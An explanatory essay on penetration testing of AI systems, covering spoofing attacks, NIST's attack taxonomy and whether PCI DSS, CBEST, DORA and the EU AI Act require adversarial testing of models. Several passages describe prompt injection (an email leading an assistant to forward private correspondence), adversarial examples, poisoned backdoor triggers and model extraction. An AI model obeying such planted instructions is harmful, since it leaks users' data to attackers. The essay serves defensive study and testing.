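# Penetration testing of AI systems and what spoofing attacks show about it

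## What a penetration test is and what it means to spoof an AI system

A penetration test is an attack on a computer system ordered by its owner. The testers look for weaknesses, try to exploit them within limits agreed with the owner, and report how far they got. The practice developed for networks and conventional software, whose rules programmers wrote. Many systems that now check faces, read road signs or answer customers contain a learned model, which is a program that acquired its behaviour from examples. To spoof such a model is to deceive it with an input made for that purpose.

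The *penetration testing* page in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists seven definitions from different standards. Most describe assessors who try to get round a system's security features, typically under constraints. They differ about the test's purpose. One treats the test as a measure of how far a system resists active attempts to compromise it, while another stresses the search for combinations of weaknesses that give more access than any single weakness would. So a buyer who wants a measurement and a tester who delivers a list of weaknesses can both call the work a penetration test. The US government's catalogue of security controls, as quoted in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 CA-8*, allows for both uses. It gives the usual constraints as time, resources and skills, though a real attacker may have more of all three.

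Before work starts, the parties write rules of engagement, which NIST (2008) describes as the detailed guidelines and constraints for carrying out the test. The rules typically specify the targets, permitted methods, hours, people to contact and conditions for stopping. The parties also agree on how much to tell the testers. According to IEEE's *Penetration Testing*, black-box testers start with only the target's identity, as an outside attacker would. White-box testers get the full documentation, source code and network diagrams. Grey-box testers get something in between, such as an ordinary user's account, which puts them in the position of a dishonest employee or someone who has stolen a password.

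### Scans, audits, red teams and bounties

Several other exercises have similar names, and sellers do not always distinguish them. The most similar is the vulnerability scan. PCI SSC, the council that sets the security standard for payment cards (PCI DSS), tells merchants in its *ASV Resource Guide* (2024) that a scan is like turning a doorknob to see whether the door is locked, while a penetration test is more like trying to pick the lock. The council had already distinguished the two in its *Information Supplement* (2008), and PCI DSS treats them as separate requirements.

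The distinction between a vulnerability assessment and a penetration test also applies to AI systems. In *Offensive Security for AI Systems*, Harguess and Ward (2025) begin a vulnerability assessment with an inventory of data sources, models, software libraries and interfaces. The assessors then look up known attacks on such components, scan the training data and settings for signs of problems, and check safeguards such as encryption. If they find that the model's interface doesn't limit the number of queries, they note it and move on. A penetration tester would send a great many queries and try to build a working copy of the model from the answers. Only the tester's result shows the owner what harm the missing limit could allow.

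*Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008) distinguishes assessments that verify whether a control meets its requirements, which is an auditor's job, from those that identify and validate exploitable weaknesses. It also points out that no single technique gives a full picture of an organisation's security. A firm may have every required control in place and still be vulnerable to an attacker who can get around them.

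Red teaming causes the most confusion because the term has two meanings. In ordinary security, a red team imitates an attacker with a definite objective, often without the defenders' knowledge. Harguess and Ward allow the team any technique a real attacker might try, within legal and ethical bounds, and include missed chances of detection among its findings. AI developers use the term more loosely. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's taxonomy of attacks on AI (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), defines red teaming as a structured effort to find flaws in an AI system, including undesirable behaviour and risks of misuse. Under this definition, a structured attempt to get offensive replies from a chatbot counts as red teaming, even if nobody imitates a particular attacker or tests any defenders.

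A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders for each fault they report. It has no fixed team and often no end date, so a lack of reports could mean that there was nothing to find or that nobody looked.

| Exercise | Who orders it | What people attempt | What evidence comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability scan | The owner, often on a schedule | To find known weaknesses, mostly with automated tools, without exploiting them | A list of possible weaknesses |
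| Penetration test | The owner, for an agreed scope and period | To exploit weaknesses within that scope | Attacks that worked, with their steps and effects |
| Red team engagement (security) | The owner's management | To reach one objective as a real attacker would | The route taken, and what the defenders noticed |
| Red teaming (AI) | The developer or the firm that uses the model | To provoke harmful or insecure behaviour of any kind | Examples of failure, sometimes with success rates |
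| Bug bounty | The owner, by open offer | To find any fault that the offer covers | Separate reports, with payment for each valid one |
| Audit | The owner, a regulator or a business partner | To check controls against written requirements | A judgement of compliance, with records |

### Why nobody can read a learned model's rules

When a cash machine keeps a card after three wrong PINs, it follows a rule that a programmer wrote, and a reviewer can check that line of code against the specification. Nobody knows how to write such a rule for recognising a stop sign in rain, at an angle and half hidden by a branch. Developers therefore collect many photographs, label each with the right answer, and start from a general formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. A training program runs a photograph through the formula, measures how far the output is from the label, adjusts the parameters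 slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this a very large number of times. The learned model is the formula with its final parameters. Language models are trained similarly, but they first learn to predict the next piece of a text and are then trained further on human examples and ratings.

Whatever rule the model has learned is spread across those numbers, and usually no single number stands for "red" or "eight-sided". The model can misread a sign even if the training code has no faults. Developers measure accuracy on ordinary photographs kept out of training, but an attacker can supply an unusual one.

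Cryptographers can often prove that an algorithm is secure under stated conditions. As Vassilev and colleagues observe, no comparable proofs exist for the machine learning algorithms in wide use, and developers adopt many defences because they appear to work. Formal verification is a partial exception. For some networks, it can prove that no change below a given size will alter the answer to a particular input, though it takes a lot of computation and scales badly to large models. The proof covers only small changes to that input and doesn't establish that the model recognises stop signs, because nobody has a formal statement of what a stop sign looks like.

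Attacks on AI systems can also be hard to repeat. Harguess and Ward list non-deterministic failure among the features that distinguish AI systems from traditional ones. Most chatbots choose their words partly at random, so the same hostile message may work once and fail the next time. This is much less true of an image classifier, which normally gives the same answer to the same picture if its parameters are fixed. A tester can send a chatbot the same message a hundred times and report how often it worked, so the trade publication SC Media goes too far when it concludes that standard methods make reproducible exploits impossible.

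Black-box, grey-box and white-box testing also mean something different when the target is a model. Vassilev and colleagues define a white-box attacker as one who knows the training data, the model's architecture (the layout of the formula) and its training settings. A grey-box attacker knows the architecture but not the parameters, and a black-box attacker can do little more than send inputs and look at outputs. Secrecy gives a model limited protection, because an attacker can train a substitute model and find an input that deceives it, and that input often deceives the real target too. Attackers who query the target directly can now evade a classifier with typically fewer than a thousand queries. White-box testing is useful because it shows what a worst-case attacker could do, including one who knows the defences and designs the attack around them (an adaptive attack).

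### Spoofing by image, voice and text

Adversarial spoofing means deceiving an AI system with an input made or altered so that the system mistakes it for something else. Vassilev and colleagues describe cases for each of the common kinds of input. With images, researchers put black and white stickers on a road sign, and a classifier no longer recognised it. With sound, Carlini and Wagner showed that they could make a speech-to-text model transcribe a recording as any sentence they chose, while keeping the recording very similar to the original. Attacks with text don't need such precise changes. Someone sends an email containing instructions for the recipient's AI assistant, and the assistant mistakes them for instructions from a person entitled to give them and forwards private correspondence to the sender.

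The stickers and the recording are adversarial examples, inputs altered on purpose so that a model gives the wrong output, and their makers found them by calculation. Criminals often attack without such calculations. In the second half of 2020, the identity service ID.me, which several US states used to check claims for unemployment benefit, counted more than 80,000 attempts to fool its verification steps by people who wore masks, used deepfakes or held up pictures and videos of somebody else. It is not clear from this figure how many succeeded. In a later case, federal prosecutors said a New Jersey man used various wigs to get fake driver's licences past the same service as part of a $2.5 million fraud. Researchers studying a commercial detector of phishing pages identified 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples about which the detector was uncertain. The attackers had relied on simple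 tricks such as cropping, masking and blurring. A tester who tries only the sophisticated methods from the research literature would therefore miss much of what attackers do.

### The attack families

NIST's taxonomy, by Vassilev and colleagues, sorts attacks by the type of system, the stage at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. An attacker may want to make the system unavailable, make it perform wrongly, extract private information or, with generative models, get around the restrictions on their use. The taxonomy has no separate family for spoofing. Most spoofs aim to make the system perform wrongly, and they fall mainly into two families.

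The first is evasion, in which the attacker alters the input to a trained model so that it gives a wrong answer. The stickers, the doctored recording and the wigs are all examples. The second is prompt injection, which works because a language model receives its instructions and its data through the same channel. In the direct form, the attacker is the user, who types instructions meant to override the operator's. In the indirect form, a third party plants instructions in a web page, document or email that the model will later read, and the victim is often the user.

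Poisoning happens earlier, while the model is still learning. The attacker inserts or changes training examples, or tampers with the model itself. In 2016, Microsoft took down its chatbot Tay, which kept learning from the people who talked to it on Twitter, after less than a day. Poisoning can also prepare a later spoof. Researchers have trained a face recognition model on poisoned pictures so that an ordinary object, such as sunglasses or an earring, would trigger a wrong identification. A tester who receives only the finished model and does not know the trigger is unlikely to find it by chance.

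Privacy attacks extract information from a model. An attacker may work out whether a person's record was in the training data, which would reveal a diagnosis if the data came from patients with a rare disease. An attacker may also recover parts of the data. Model extraction, which the taxonomy classes as a privacy attack, targets the model's design and parameters. It doesn't deceive anyone, but it can help attackers with spoofing, because they can prepare deceptive inputs on a good copy of the model.

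MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. In one case, researchers built an imitation of Proofpoint's email filter and used what they learned from it to evade the real one. Vassilev and colleagues note that this and similar evasions in the catalogue were demonstrations and did not lead to attacks in the wild. Harguess and Ward recommend that assessors consult ATLAS after completing the inventory, to see which attacks have worked on similar models. This is a sensible way to begin, though assessors can hardly use a catalogue of known attacks to anticipate new ones.

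### Two questions about commissioned attacks

"AI penetration testing" can also mean using AI to attack ordinary networks and software. Vassilev and colleagues briefly mention that defenders could use such tools to find flaws before criminals do. Spoofing is relevant only to tests that target an AI system, whatever tools the testers use. For example, one language model might generate hostile messages, a second receive them and a third judge the replies. This is still a test of an AI system because the second model is the target.

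Such tests raise two questions. The first is whether an attack commissioned by the owner, with an agreed scope and limited time, can find a learned model's weaknesses. The second is what a test that found nothing implies if researchers and criminals keep spoofing models of the same kind. A working exploit proves that a weakness exists, but a failed attempt may mean either that the system is strong or that the testers ran out of time. With conventional software, a reviewer can reduce this doubt by reading the code, but doing so helps little with a learned model.

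Vassilev and colleagues give some reason for pessimism about the second question. They warn that current evaluations may underestimate what attackers with more time, resources or luck could find, and that a result describes a model only at one moment. They also say that researchers have repeatedly published defences after testing them against weak attacks, and that stronger attacks then broke them. Tramèr and colleagues got past 13 defences by designing their attacks with knowledge of those defences.

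## How payment and financial firms are required to run penetration tests

Firms that store, process or transmit payment card data have to follow PCI DSS, and many of them must have their systems penetration-tested at least once a year. The standard was not written with machine learning models in mind, but it shows what a compulsory test involves, including who may test, how often, what the test must cover and what the firm has to do about the faults. Large banks in the UK and the EU also undergo a more demanding exercise, in which testers imitate particular attackers on live systems.

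American Express, Discover, JCB, Mastercard and Visa founded the PCI Security Standards Council, and they, not the Council, enforce its standard. They do this through the banks that process merchants' card payments, which require compliance in their contracts with merchants. A merchant that doesn't comply risks financial penalties and can lose the right to take cards. Other contracts extend the requirement to firms that never charge a card. The Council's *Penetration Testing Guidance* (2017) includes the example of a hosting company with no card transactions of its own. It has to comply because its customer, an online shop, relies on it for critical security services and made compliance a term of their contract.

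Merchants that assess themselves fill in a questionnaire, and how they take cards determines which version they use and whether they need a penetration test. Those that take cards only through another company's web-based terminal, on an isolated computer, need neither scans nor penetration tests, according to CompliancePoint's *PCI DSS v4.0 Vulnerability Scanning and Penetration Testing Requirements*.

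### The seven clauses of Requirement 11.4

Requirement 11.4 of PCI DSS v4.0.1, the current version, contains the rules on penetration testing. The PCI Security Standards Council's *PCI DSS v4.0.1 SAQ D for Service Providers r2* (2025), a self-assessment questionnaire for companies that handle card data on behalf of others, includes all seven clauses.

Clause 11.4.1 requires a firm to document a testing method and follow it. The method must cover critical systems and the whole perimeter of the cardholder data environment (CDE), which means the people, processes and technology that store, process or transmit card data. Testers must attack the network, its operating systems and the applications that run on them. In the applications, they must look for at least the common coding faults listed elsewhere in the standard. The firm must consider threats and vulnerabilities from the past 12 months.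 It must also set out how it will assess the risk of what the testers find, and keep the results and repair records for at least 12 months. SECURITM's *Requirement 11.4*, a reprint of version 4.0, describes the aim as simulating attacks by "a competent manual attacker".

The standard lets firms use any testing method that the industry accepts. Under the University of South Carolina's *Penetration Testing Standard*, for instance, testers follow both the Council's guidance and NIST's 2008 technical guide by Scarfone and colleagues. The hosting company's testers also used NIST's guide. They planned the test, explored the network, attacked it, analysed the results and reported them. Whenever they gained access to a machine, they went back to exploring, using that machine to learn more about the network.

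Clause 11.4.3 requires external testers to attack whatever an outsider can reach from a public network. Clause 11.4.2 requires internal testers to attack the cardholder data environment (CDE) both from the firm's other networks and from inside it, which covers the case of an intruder who has already got past the perimeter. The current requirement is stricter than in 2015, when the Council told firms that they did not need to test from within the CDE against the servers there.

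| Activity | Minimum frequency | Also required after |
|---|---|---|
| Internal and external penetration tests | Every 12 months | A significant upgrade or change to infrastructure or applications |
| Tests of network segmentation, most firms | Every 12 months | Any change to the segmentation |
| Tests of network segmentation, service providers | Every 6 months | Any change to the segmentation |
| Internal and external vulnerability scans | Every 3 months | Any significant change |

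PCI DSS has no fixed definition of a significant change. In its guidance, the Council leaves the decision to each firm and suggests that a change may count if it could affect the security of the network or allow access to card data. So two firms could make the same upgrade, or retrain the same model, and only one might order a new test.

The tester may be an employee or an outsider but must be independent of the people who manage the target systems. An outside company that assesses a firm's compliance may also carry out its penetration test, unless it helped to install, maintain or support those systems. The Council names several well-known certificates but does not endorse them or require testers to hold any particular one. It advises buyers to ask which similar organisations and technologies the tester has worked with. This leaves much of the responsibility for choosing a competent tester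 to the buyer, who may know little about penetration testing.

Under clause 11.4.4, the firm must correct the weaknesses the testers found, and the testers must then repeat the test to confirm the fixes. How the firm corrects each weakness depends on its own assessment of the risk. The rule for external scans after a significant change is less flexible, because the firm must resolve every vulnerability that scores 4.0 or more on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, a public scale that runs to 10.

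Clauses 11.4.5 and 11.4.6 cover segmentation, which means separating the CDE from a firm's other networks, usually with firewalls. A firm that does this well has fewer systems to bring under the standard, so it has a financial reason to believe the separation works. Testers must test every segmentation control in use and confirm that the controls isolate the CDE from all systems the firm has declared out of scope. In a network with a great many segments, the Council lets them test a representative selection, provided they try each type of control.

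Service providers used to test their segmentation once a year, but testing every six months became compulsory for them on 1 February 2018, according to the PCI Security Standards Council's *How does PCI DSS Requirement 11.3.4.1 impact timing of penetration tests*. The Council's later *How often must service providers test penetration testing segmentation controls* (2025) clarifies that tests must be no more than six months apart. A provider that tests in January and again in November has broken the rule, even though it tested twice that year.

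Since 31 March 2025, clause 11.4.7 has required providers whose customers share infrastructure, such as cloud providers, to support their customers' external penetration tests. They can either show evidence, redacted if necessary, that somebody has already tested the infrastructure the customer uses, or give the customer prompt access to test it. According to the Council's commentary, reprinted by WithPCI, a provider cannot forbid penetration testing on the grounds that one customer's testers might disrupt another customer's systems.

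### One test from scope to report

The PCI Security Standards Council's *Penetration Testing Guidance* (2015, revised 2017) describes an illustrative test of a women's clothing retailer with three online shops, in enough detail to show how the parties make their decisions. The first shop runs on another company's platform. The other two run on the same shopping software, which the retailer wrote itself. Firewalls separate the web servers, application servers and databases.

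The retailer and the testers begin by setting the scope. A firm is responsible for defining its own CDE and critical systems, and the Council recommends that it review the list with the tester so that they don't miss anything. They include every external address the web servers use. They also include the server that translates the shops' names into network addresses, because an attacker who controlled it could send customers to a fraudulent copy of the shop. They leave out the servers that deliver product pictures, since no card numbers pass through them. The third shop should match the second except in its products and appearance, so the testers only sample it. They will test it in full if they find material differences.

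The retailer and the testers then agree on the rules of engagement. The retailer has no suitable copy of its shops to attack, so the testers will test the live ones. They may work only outside peak hours and must notify the retailer before they run any exploit code. At the end of each day, they must identify every account they created and every order they placed. The Council also advises the parties to agree beforehand on what the testers should do if they find that a real attacker has already broken in. For example, they might stop the test until the firm has dealt with the intrusion.

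Under one of these rules, the retailer agrees to lift any block that its intrusion prevention system, which blocks suspicious traffic, places on the testers, because the schedule doesn't give them enough time to find ways around it. The Council's more general reason for such arrangements is that the test should establish whether the services themselves can be exploited, in case the protective system fails or an attacker gets past it. The testers can cover more ground this way, but the retailer learns little about whether its defences would have stopped them.

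The parties also agree on success criteria, which determine when the testers can stop. In this case they need not continue once they extract data from either database or gain command-line access to any of the web servers. The Council recommends such criteria because testers might otherwise go further than the firm expected, but a team that stops after its first successful route into a database may leave several others undiscovered.

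Before attacking, the testers compare the agreed scope with the latest vulnerability scan and search public records for anything the retailer forgot. They find a disaster-recovery site. The retailer confirms that it owns the site, and the parties add it to the scope.

The testers then identify the services running on each machine, and automated tools match these against databases of known vulnerabilities to produce a list of possible weaknesses, which the testers must confirm by trying to exploit them. Automation helps most at the network layer, where services behave in standard ways, but the Council does not accept a tool's output as a penetration test, because a tool cannot determine the real risk. Applications need more manual work. The testers explore the shops with and without a login and can complete a purchase up to the order confirmation. In general, the Council wants them to try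 every type of account, to see whether an ordinary customer could get an administrator's powers or see somebody else's data. If they break in, they try to get further, within limits that the parties set in advance to protect the live shops.

The testers report three serious weaknesses. One lets a person with a login to a server's management page run their own code on the server. Another lets an attacker run a script in a customer's browser, and the third exposes files outside the folders meant for visitors. The medium-risk findings include outdated encryption. The testers rate two findings as low risk. The backup site has no intrusion prevention, and an attacker could tie up the web servers with very slow requests.

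These last two findings show how much the test depends on its purpose. The Council calls both serious for a retailer but not relevant to PCI DSS, and the retailer can get a "clean report" without correcting them. The retailer corrects all the high and medium findings within 90 days, and the testers document that the corrections worked, but an attacker could still stop the shops from trading for an afternoon.

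At the end of a test, the testers tell the firm about everything they changed. Somebody then has to remove the test accounts and tools, which a real attacker could otherwise use, and restore any protective settings the firm relaxed. If testers find card data, they should tell the firm immediately and keep as little of it as possible. The Council warns them against copying a whole database to their own machines as proof.

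The report should explain what the testers attacked and how, what restrictions they worked under, and whether each weakness could lead into the CDE. The Council says a bare list of vulnerabilities does not serve the purpose of the test. Its checklist for buyers includes questions about time limits and about whether the testers demonstrated attempts to exploit what they found. The Council also acknowledges that even thorough testers may miss some instances of a fault. If they find a scripting flaw on one page, the firm should look for it on other pages, because the programmers may have repeated the mistake.

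### Why the Council prefers informed testers

In 2015 the PCI Security Standards Council wrote in its penetration testing guidance that black-box tests offered "very little in the way of value" for PCI DSS. The 2017 edition removed this phrase and said only that such tests may need more time, money and resources to meet the requirements. Both editions say that white-box and grey-box tests give more accurate and comprehensive results.

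The objection is mainly about how testers spend their time. The Council explained in its earlier supplement, *Requirement 11.3 Penetration Testing*, that a black-box tester must locate the systems before attempting any exploits. The firm therefore pays for days of searching for information it could have supplied in a network diagram. Testers without that diagram might also miss part of the CDE, and the standard requires them to cover its whole perimeter.

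The Council's example of a clothing chain with six shops shows what testers can find with additional information. The external testers examined the shops' public addresses and found nothing of note, since they could reach only secure remote connections. A tester with only this view would have given the chain a good report. The internal testers received access to the office network and to the general network in two shops, and the internal addresses of the tills' network. They found that a firewall allowed unrestricted traffic from a shop's general network to its tills, although the chain believed it had separated the two. They also found that an application on the server behind the tills still accepted its default login, which they used to gain administrator access.

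Real attackers often have more time than testers, and giving testers a network diagram makes up for some of the difference. A black-box test can be more realistic because real outsiders also start without a diagram. This matters more when a firm wants to know whether its staff would notice an attack, because searching a network leaves traces that an alert defender could see, and a tester who already has the diagram can skip much of the searching.

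### Tests modelled on particular attackers

Financial supervisors care a good deal about whether staff would notice an attack. CBEST, a UK programme that the Bank of England runs with the Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority, uses threat-led penetration tests. Threat intelligence specialists first study who is likely to attack a firm, what those attackers would want and how they usually work. The testers then imitate those attackers. According to the Bank of England's *2025 CBEST thematic*, the tests assess a firm's protection, detection and response, so they test the defenders too. In the clothing retailer's test, by contrast, the defenders agreed to let the testers through.

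The CBEST programme had been running for ten years by 2024. The Bank of England's *2024 CBEST thematic* (2024) describes its role in protecting systemically important firms, whose failure could damage the wider financial system. Banks, insurers, asset managers and market infrastructures have taken part. The tests focus on what Linklaters' *Cyber focus UK regulators publish 2023 CBEST findings* (2023) calls a firm's important business services, which for a bank would include customers' payments.

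Regulation Tomorrow's *2024 CBEST thematic findings* (2024) notes that CBEST testers attack live corporate environments. Under PCI DSS, a merchant may instead have its testers attack a separate copy of its systems to avoid disruption, as long as the copy has the same controls and the merchant corrects the live systems afterwards. A copy would be of limited use in CBEST because, even if it contained the same software as the bank, nobody would be watching its alarms during an ordinary working day.

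The EU has a similar framework, TIBER-EU, which its central banks adopted in 2018. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, legally requires threat-led testing by the financial firms that the authorities select. These firms must normally test the live systems that support their critical functions at least every three years. Some may use their own employees as testers, but the threat intelligence must then come from outside the firm. Technical standards that the European Commission adopted in 2025 set out how the authorities choose firms and how a test proceeds.

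An annual PCI test covers a defined environment fairly broadly, and thousands of merchants of very different sizes can order one. A threat-led test follows a few plausible attacks in depth and needs intelligence specialists, skilled testers and a supervisor's attention. A bank learns more from it about how it would cope with a capable intruder, but testers following a few routes may miss ordinary faults elsewhere in the network. The result also depends on the intelligence, because testers have no particular reason to try a method of attack that the specialists didn't anticipate.

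### Whether compulsory tests make firms safer

Financial firms still had basic weaknesses after ten years of CBEST. FIN.'s *Regulators publish cyber findings for 2024* reports that regulators found continued gaps in firms' foundational defences, and that detecting attackers and responding to incidents were among the areas that needed attention. The 2025 findings again described gaps, according to Regulation Tomorrow. Despite these gaps, the 2025 report contains no new expectations, according to A&O Shearman's *UK regulators publish joint 2025 CBEST thematic report* (2026).

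These findings are good evidence that the tests uncover real weaknesses, since the testers found them at large, closely supervised firms that knew what their regulators wanted. They are much weaker evidence on whether the tests made those firms harder to attack. Judging that would require following the same firms over several years or comparing them with similar untested firms, but the regulators' summaries combine the findings from the firms that took part. Basic gaps might persist because firms don't learn from the tests, or because new systems and new staff bring back old mistakes as fast as firms correct them.

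Publishing CBEST results may help other firms a little. Until 2023, according to Linklaters, the regulators shared the results only with the participating firms. Other firms can now read about common weaknesses without paying for their own test, though they still have to find out whether they have the same weaknesses.

A PCI DSS compliance rate would measure the share of firms that ordered the required penetration test and made the required fixes, but not how many weaknesses the testers missed.

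Requirement 11.4 gives firms some room to buy the narrowest test that passes, a common complaint about compulsory testing. The firm defines its own CDE, decides which changes are significant and assesses the risk of the findings. It also doesn't have to test for social engineering, the manipulation of people into giving away information or access. The Council only suggests that a firm consider recording its reasons for leaving this out, particularly if it suffered such attacks in the past year.

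The hosting company ordered more than the minimum test, and its testers sent phishing emails to administrators and tried to enter the data centre. The antivirus software caught the emails, and the testers did not get into the building. On the office network, they took over accounts with weak passwords and old accounts that nobody had ever used. Because none of these accounts let them reach the servers in the CDE, the weak password policy did not affect the company's compliance, and the testers did not return to check whether it had improved.

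In the standard's defence, it is meant to protect card data. The card brands want to know whether an intruder with a foothold in the office network could reach the card servers, and the testers established that an intruder could not do so by the methods they tried. The standard also limits how far a firm can narrow the test. The testers must cover the whole perimeter of the CDE, check that the systems outside it are isolated, and test again after the firm has corrected the weaknesses that matter for card data.

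I find this defence convincing for card data, because a cardholder data environment has a boundary that testers can try to cross, but the defence doesn't support any wider claim about the firm.

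## Whether the rules require AI systems to be attacked

Few rules require anyone to attack an AI system. As of October 2026, the clearest binding duty is in the EU, where the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to do adversarial testing. A bank that builds a chatbot on one of those models does not take on that duty. Many banks and shops must have their networks and applications penetration-tested, but those rules were written for ordinary software. Otherwise, authorities mostly recommend attack testing, or require systems to be secure and let the firm decide how to demonstrate it.

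### When an AI system falls under PCI DSS

PCI DSS does not mention AI by name, as jcmunera points out in *AI and PCI DSS*. Less than two years after the current version came out, Revilla, who founded a payment software project, complained in *PCI DSS and the AI Agent Era* that it doesn't address agents, which are AI systems that take actions such as querying databases or changing code. AI systems can still fall under the standard, because scope depends on what a system does and what it can reach.

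The PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024) applies to systems that handle account data, meaning card numbers and associated details such as PINs and security codes. It also covers components with unrestricted connections to those systems, and anything else that could affect the security of the data. Its examples include fraud monitoring systems, many of which are now machine learning models, and security systems such as authentication servers and CCTV. A firm may exclude a component only if an attacker who had taken it over still could not endanger the card data.

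For example, a shop's chatbot that answers questions about opening hours is in scope if it shares an undivided network with the payment servers, even if no customer ever tells it a card number. Running it on a properly isolated network takes it out of scope.

The Council's newest guidance applies the same reasoning to less obvious cases. According to Help Net Security's *PCI SSC calls for human approval of AI agent actions*, a firm should consider whether the model was trained on account data and which tools an agent can use. Many firms replace card numbers with tokens, stand-in values that are useless to a thief. If an agent can read tokens and call the tool that turns them back into card numbers, it has access to the card numbers for the purposes of scope.

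InfoCity's *AI в платёжной среде* (2026), a Russian-language trade article, suggests that firms work out a system's architecture, data and functions before asking which requirement mentions AI. This is good advice because a model usually comes with databases, plug-ins and connections to other systems, any of which can bring it into scope.

### What the PCI Council recommends

The Council published a set of AI principles in September 2025. Only one is a "must", and it restates firms' existing duty to deploy and manage AI systems in compliance with whichever PCI requirements apply. The rest are guidance on what AI systems should be, should not be and may be.

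Several of the principles concern attacks. The PCI Security Standards Council wants firms to protect AI systems against prompt injection and data poisoning, including attacks intended to produce fraudulent payments. It expects people to try to manipulate any AI system open to the public, and it tells firms to treat an AI system as a potential malicious insider when they analyse threats. It also recommends validating AI systems before and throughout deployment, partly because their behaviour can drift.

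For validation, the principles refer firms to Requirements 6 and 11 of PCI DSS but don't mention penetration testing. Requirement 11 includes the annual penetration test but also covers vulnerability scans and intrusion detection, so a firm could read the reference as a suggestion to attack the model or as a reminder to monitor it.

*Security Considerations for AI Systems*, which the Council published in autumn 2026, is more specific. Help Net Security reports that the document recommends testing a system's safeguards, including adversarial testing of whether somebody can get round its restrictions, before extensive functional testing or trials with users. A firm that leaves adversarial testing until the end may have to remove a permission that it has already built a product around.

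The guidance also advises against giving one AI system access to sensitive data, a way to communicate with the outside world and unrestricted input from untrusted sources. An attacker could plant instructions in the input that make such a system send the data out. If a task needs all three, the Council recommends dividing it among agents with different permissions. A tester could check whether that division holds when one of the agents follows hostile instructions. The guidance also says that incident response plans and periodic tests should cover prompt injection, model poisoning and agents that act outside their approved scope.

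Adversarial testing of restrictions is still narrower than adversarial testing in general. It applies to an agent that is allowed to refund small purchases but not large ones. It may not cover a fraud model that mistakes a criminal's purchase for a customer's, because the criminal has broken no restriction on the model.

The guidance is not mandatory, and the official standards take precedence wherever the two differ, according to the PCI Security Standards Council's press release of 8 October, *New guidance responds to a payments environment where AI increasingly shapes safeguards* (2026). In *Just Published*, the Council's announcement, Malone (2026) calls the document an information supplement. The Council had already noted in PCI DSS that such supplements do not replace or extend any requirement.

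### Whether the annual card-data test reaches the model

Even if PCI DSS covers a firm's AI system, its requirement for penetration tests doesn't necessarily mean that the firm must have that system penetration-tested. Requirement 11.4 sets out which parts of the cardholder data environment (CDE) testers must cover, but it doesn't require them to attack every function of every component in scope.

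In practice, testers will often attack the systems around a model. Suppose a payment company runs a fraud-scoring model inside its CDE. The testers can attack the server's operating system, look for weak passwords and try to reach the model's interface without permission. If they get in, they might be able to read card data or switch the model off. Testers can make these useful findings without knowing anything about machine learning.

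A criminal with a stolen card might instead find out which purchases the model classifies as normal. He could keep the amounts small and choose shops like those the cardholder uses. If the model approves the purchases, he has spoofed it without accessing the server or exposing any more card data. The testers could do the same, but nothing in Requirement 11.4 clearly requires them to. The standard exists to protect account data, not to limit the bank's losses from fraudulent purchases.

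The argument for testing a model's behaviour is much stronger when deceiving the model exposes card data. An AI customer service agent might have access to payment records, and a hostile message might cause it to show one customer's records to another. Testers are supposed to find out how far an attacker could get, and here an attacker could reach the data by typing a sentence. Requirement 6.2.4 of the standard lists software faults that testers must look for, including injection flaws, manipulation of input data and abuse of an application's normal functions. Prompt injection fits these descriptions fairly well, although the list doesn't name it.

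Two further provisions support this reading. The firm must consider the past year's threats, so if somebody manipulated its chatbot in March, it should not ignore that in September. The list in Requirement 6.2.4 also includes any vulnerability that the firm's own process has rated as high-risk, so giving prompt injection this rating brings it into the firm's application test. A firm that wants a cheaper test therefore has a reason to choose a lower rating.

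An assessor would have trouble enforcing the broader reading. The PCI Security Standards Council has assessors examine documents and interview staff to confirm that a firm's testing method includes each listed element. None of those elements mentions a model's behaviour. If a firm thoroughly tested its chatbot's web server without sending the chatbot any hostile messages, the assessor would have no specific line in the standard on which to fail it.

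If the firm rents its model from a cloud provider, the provider's infrastructure tests would not show how the model responds to hostile text once the firm has added its own instructions and connected its own databases.

So an AI system in scope may well undergo a Requirement 11.4 test, but the test is certain to cover the model's behaviour only if the firm and the testers write this into the scope. Some people in the industry want to change this. Laudermilk's slides for a PCI community meeting, *Including AI Risks Within Your Targeted Risk Analysis*, list best practices, including that penetration testing "must evolve" to include how attackers exploit AI models and agents. The Council has not made this speaker's recommendation a rule.

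The standard's commentary on Requirement 11.4 warns that a test that finds nothing usually reflects shortcomings in the tester. With an AI system, the buyer should also consider that a competent tester may have attacked only the servers.

### High-risk systems in the EU

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, deals with attacks on models more directly. Article 15 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, providers must take measures against data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality. The article doesn't name prompt injection but probably covers it, because it describes adversarial examples as inputs designed to make a model err.

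Article 15 requires systems to be resilient but does not require anyone to attack them. Article 9 requires the provider to test the system before selling it, against measures and thresholds chosen in advance. A provider could choose to measure only accuracy on ordinary inputs, but it would then have very little evidence that the system could withstand an attacker. A regulator could see this from the test reports, which the technical documentation must include. The Act therefore gives providers a strong reason to commission attacks, but it does not specify who should carry them out or how hard they should try. For most categories of high-risk system, the provider also assesses its own compliance.

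These duties are not yet in force. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems that count as high-risk because of their use, such as those that assess job applicants or borrowers, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already need safety approval.

Providers also lack an agreed way to show that they comply. Once the EU has formally recognised a technical standard, regulators will presume that a provider who follows it meets the corresponding part of the Act. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have drafted a standard on cybersecurity, *prEN 18282*. The draft entered its enquiry stage, in which national bodies comment on the text, in May 2026, and is listed for publication on 12 January 2027. If it is published on time, providers will have less than eleven months to apply it before the first deadline.

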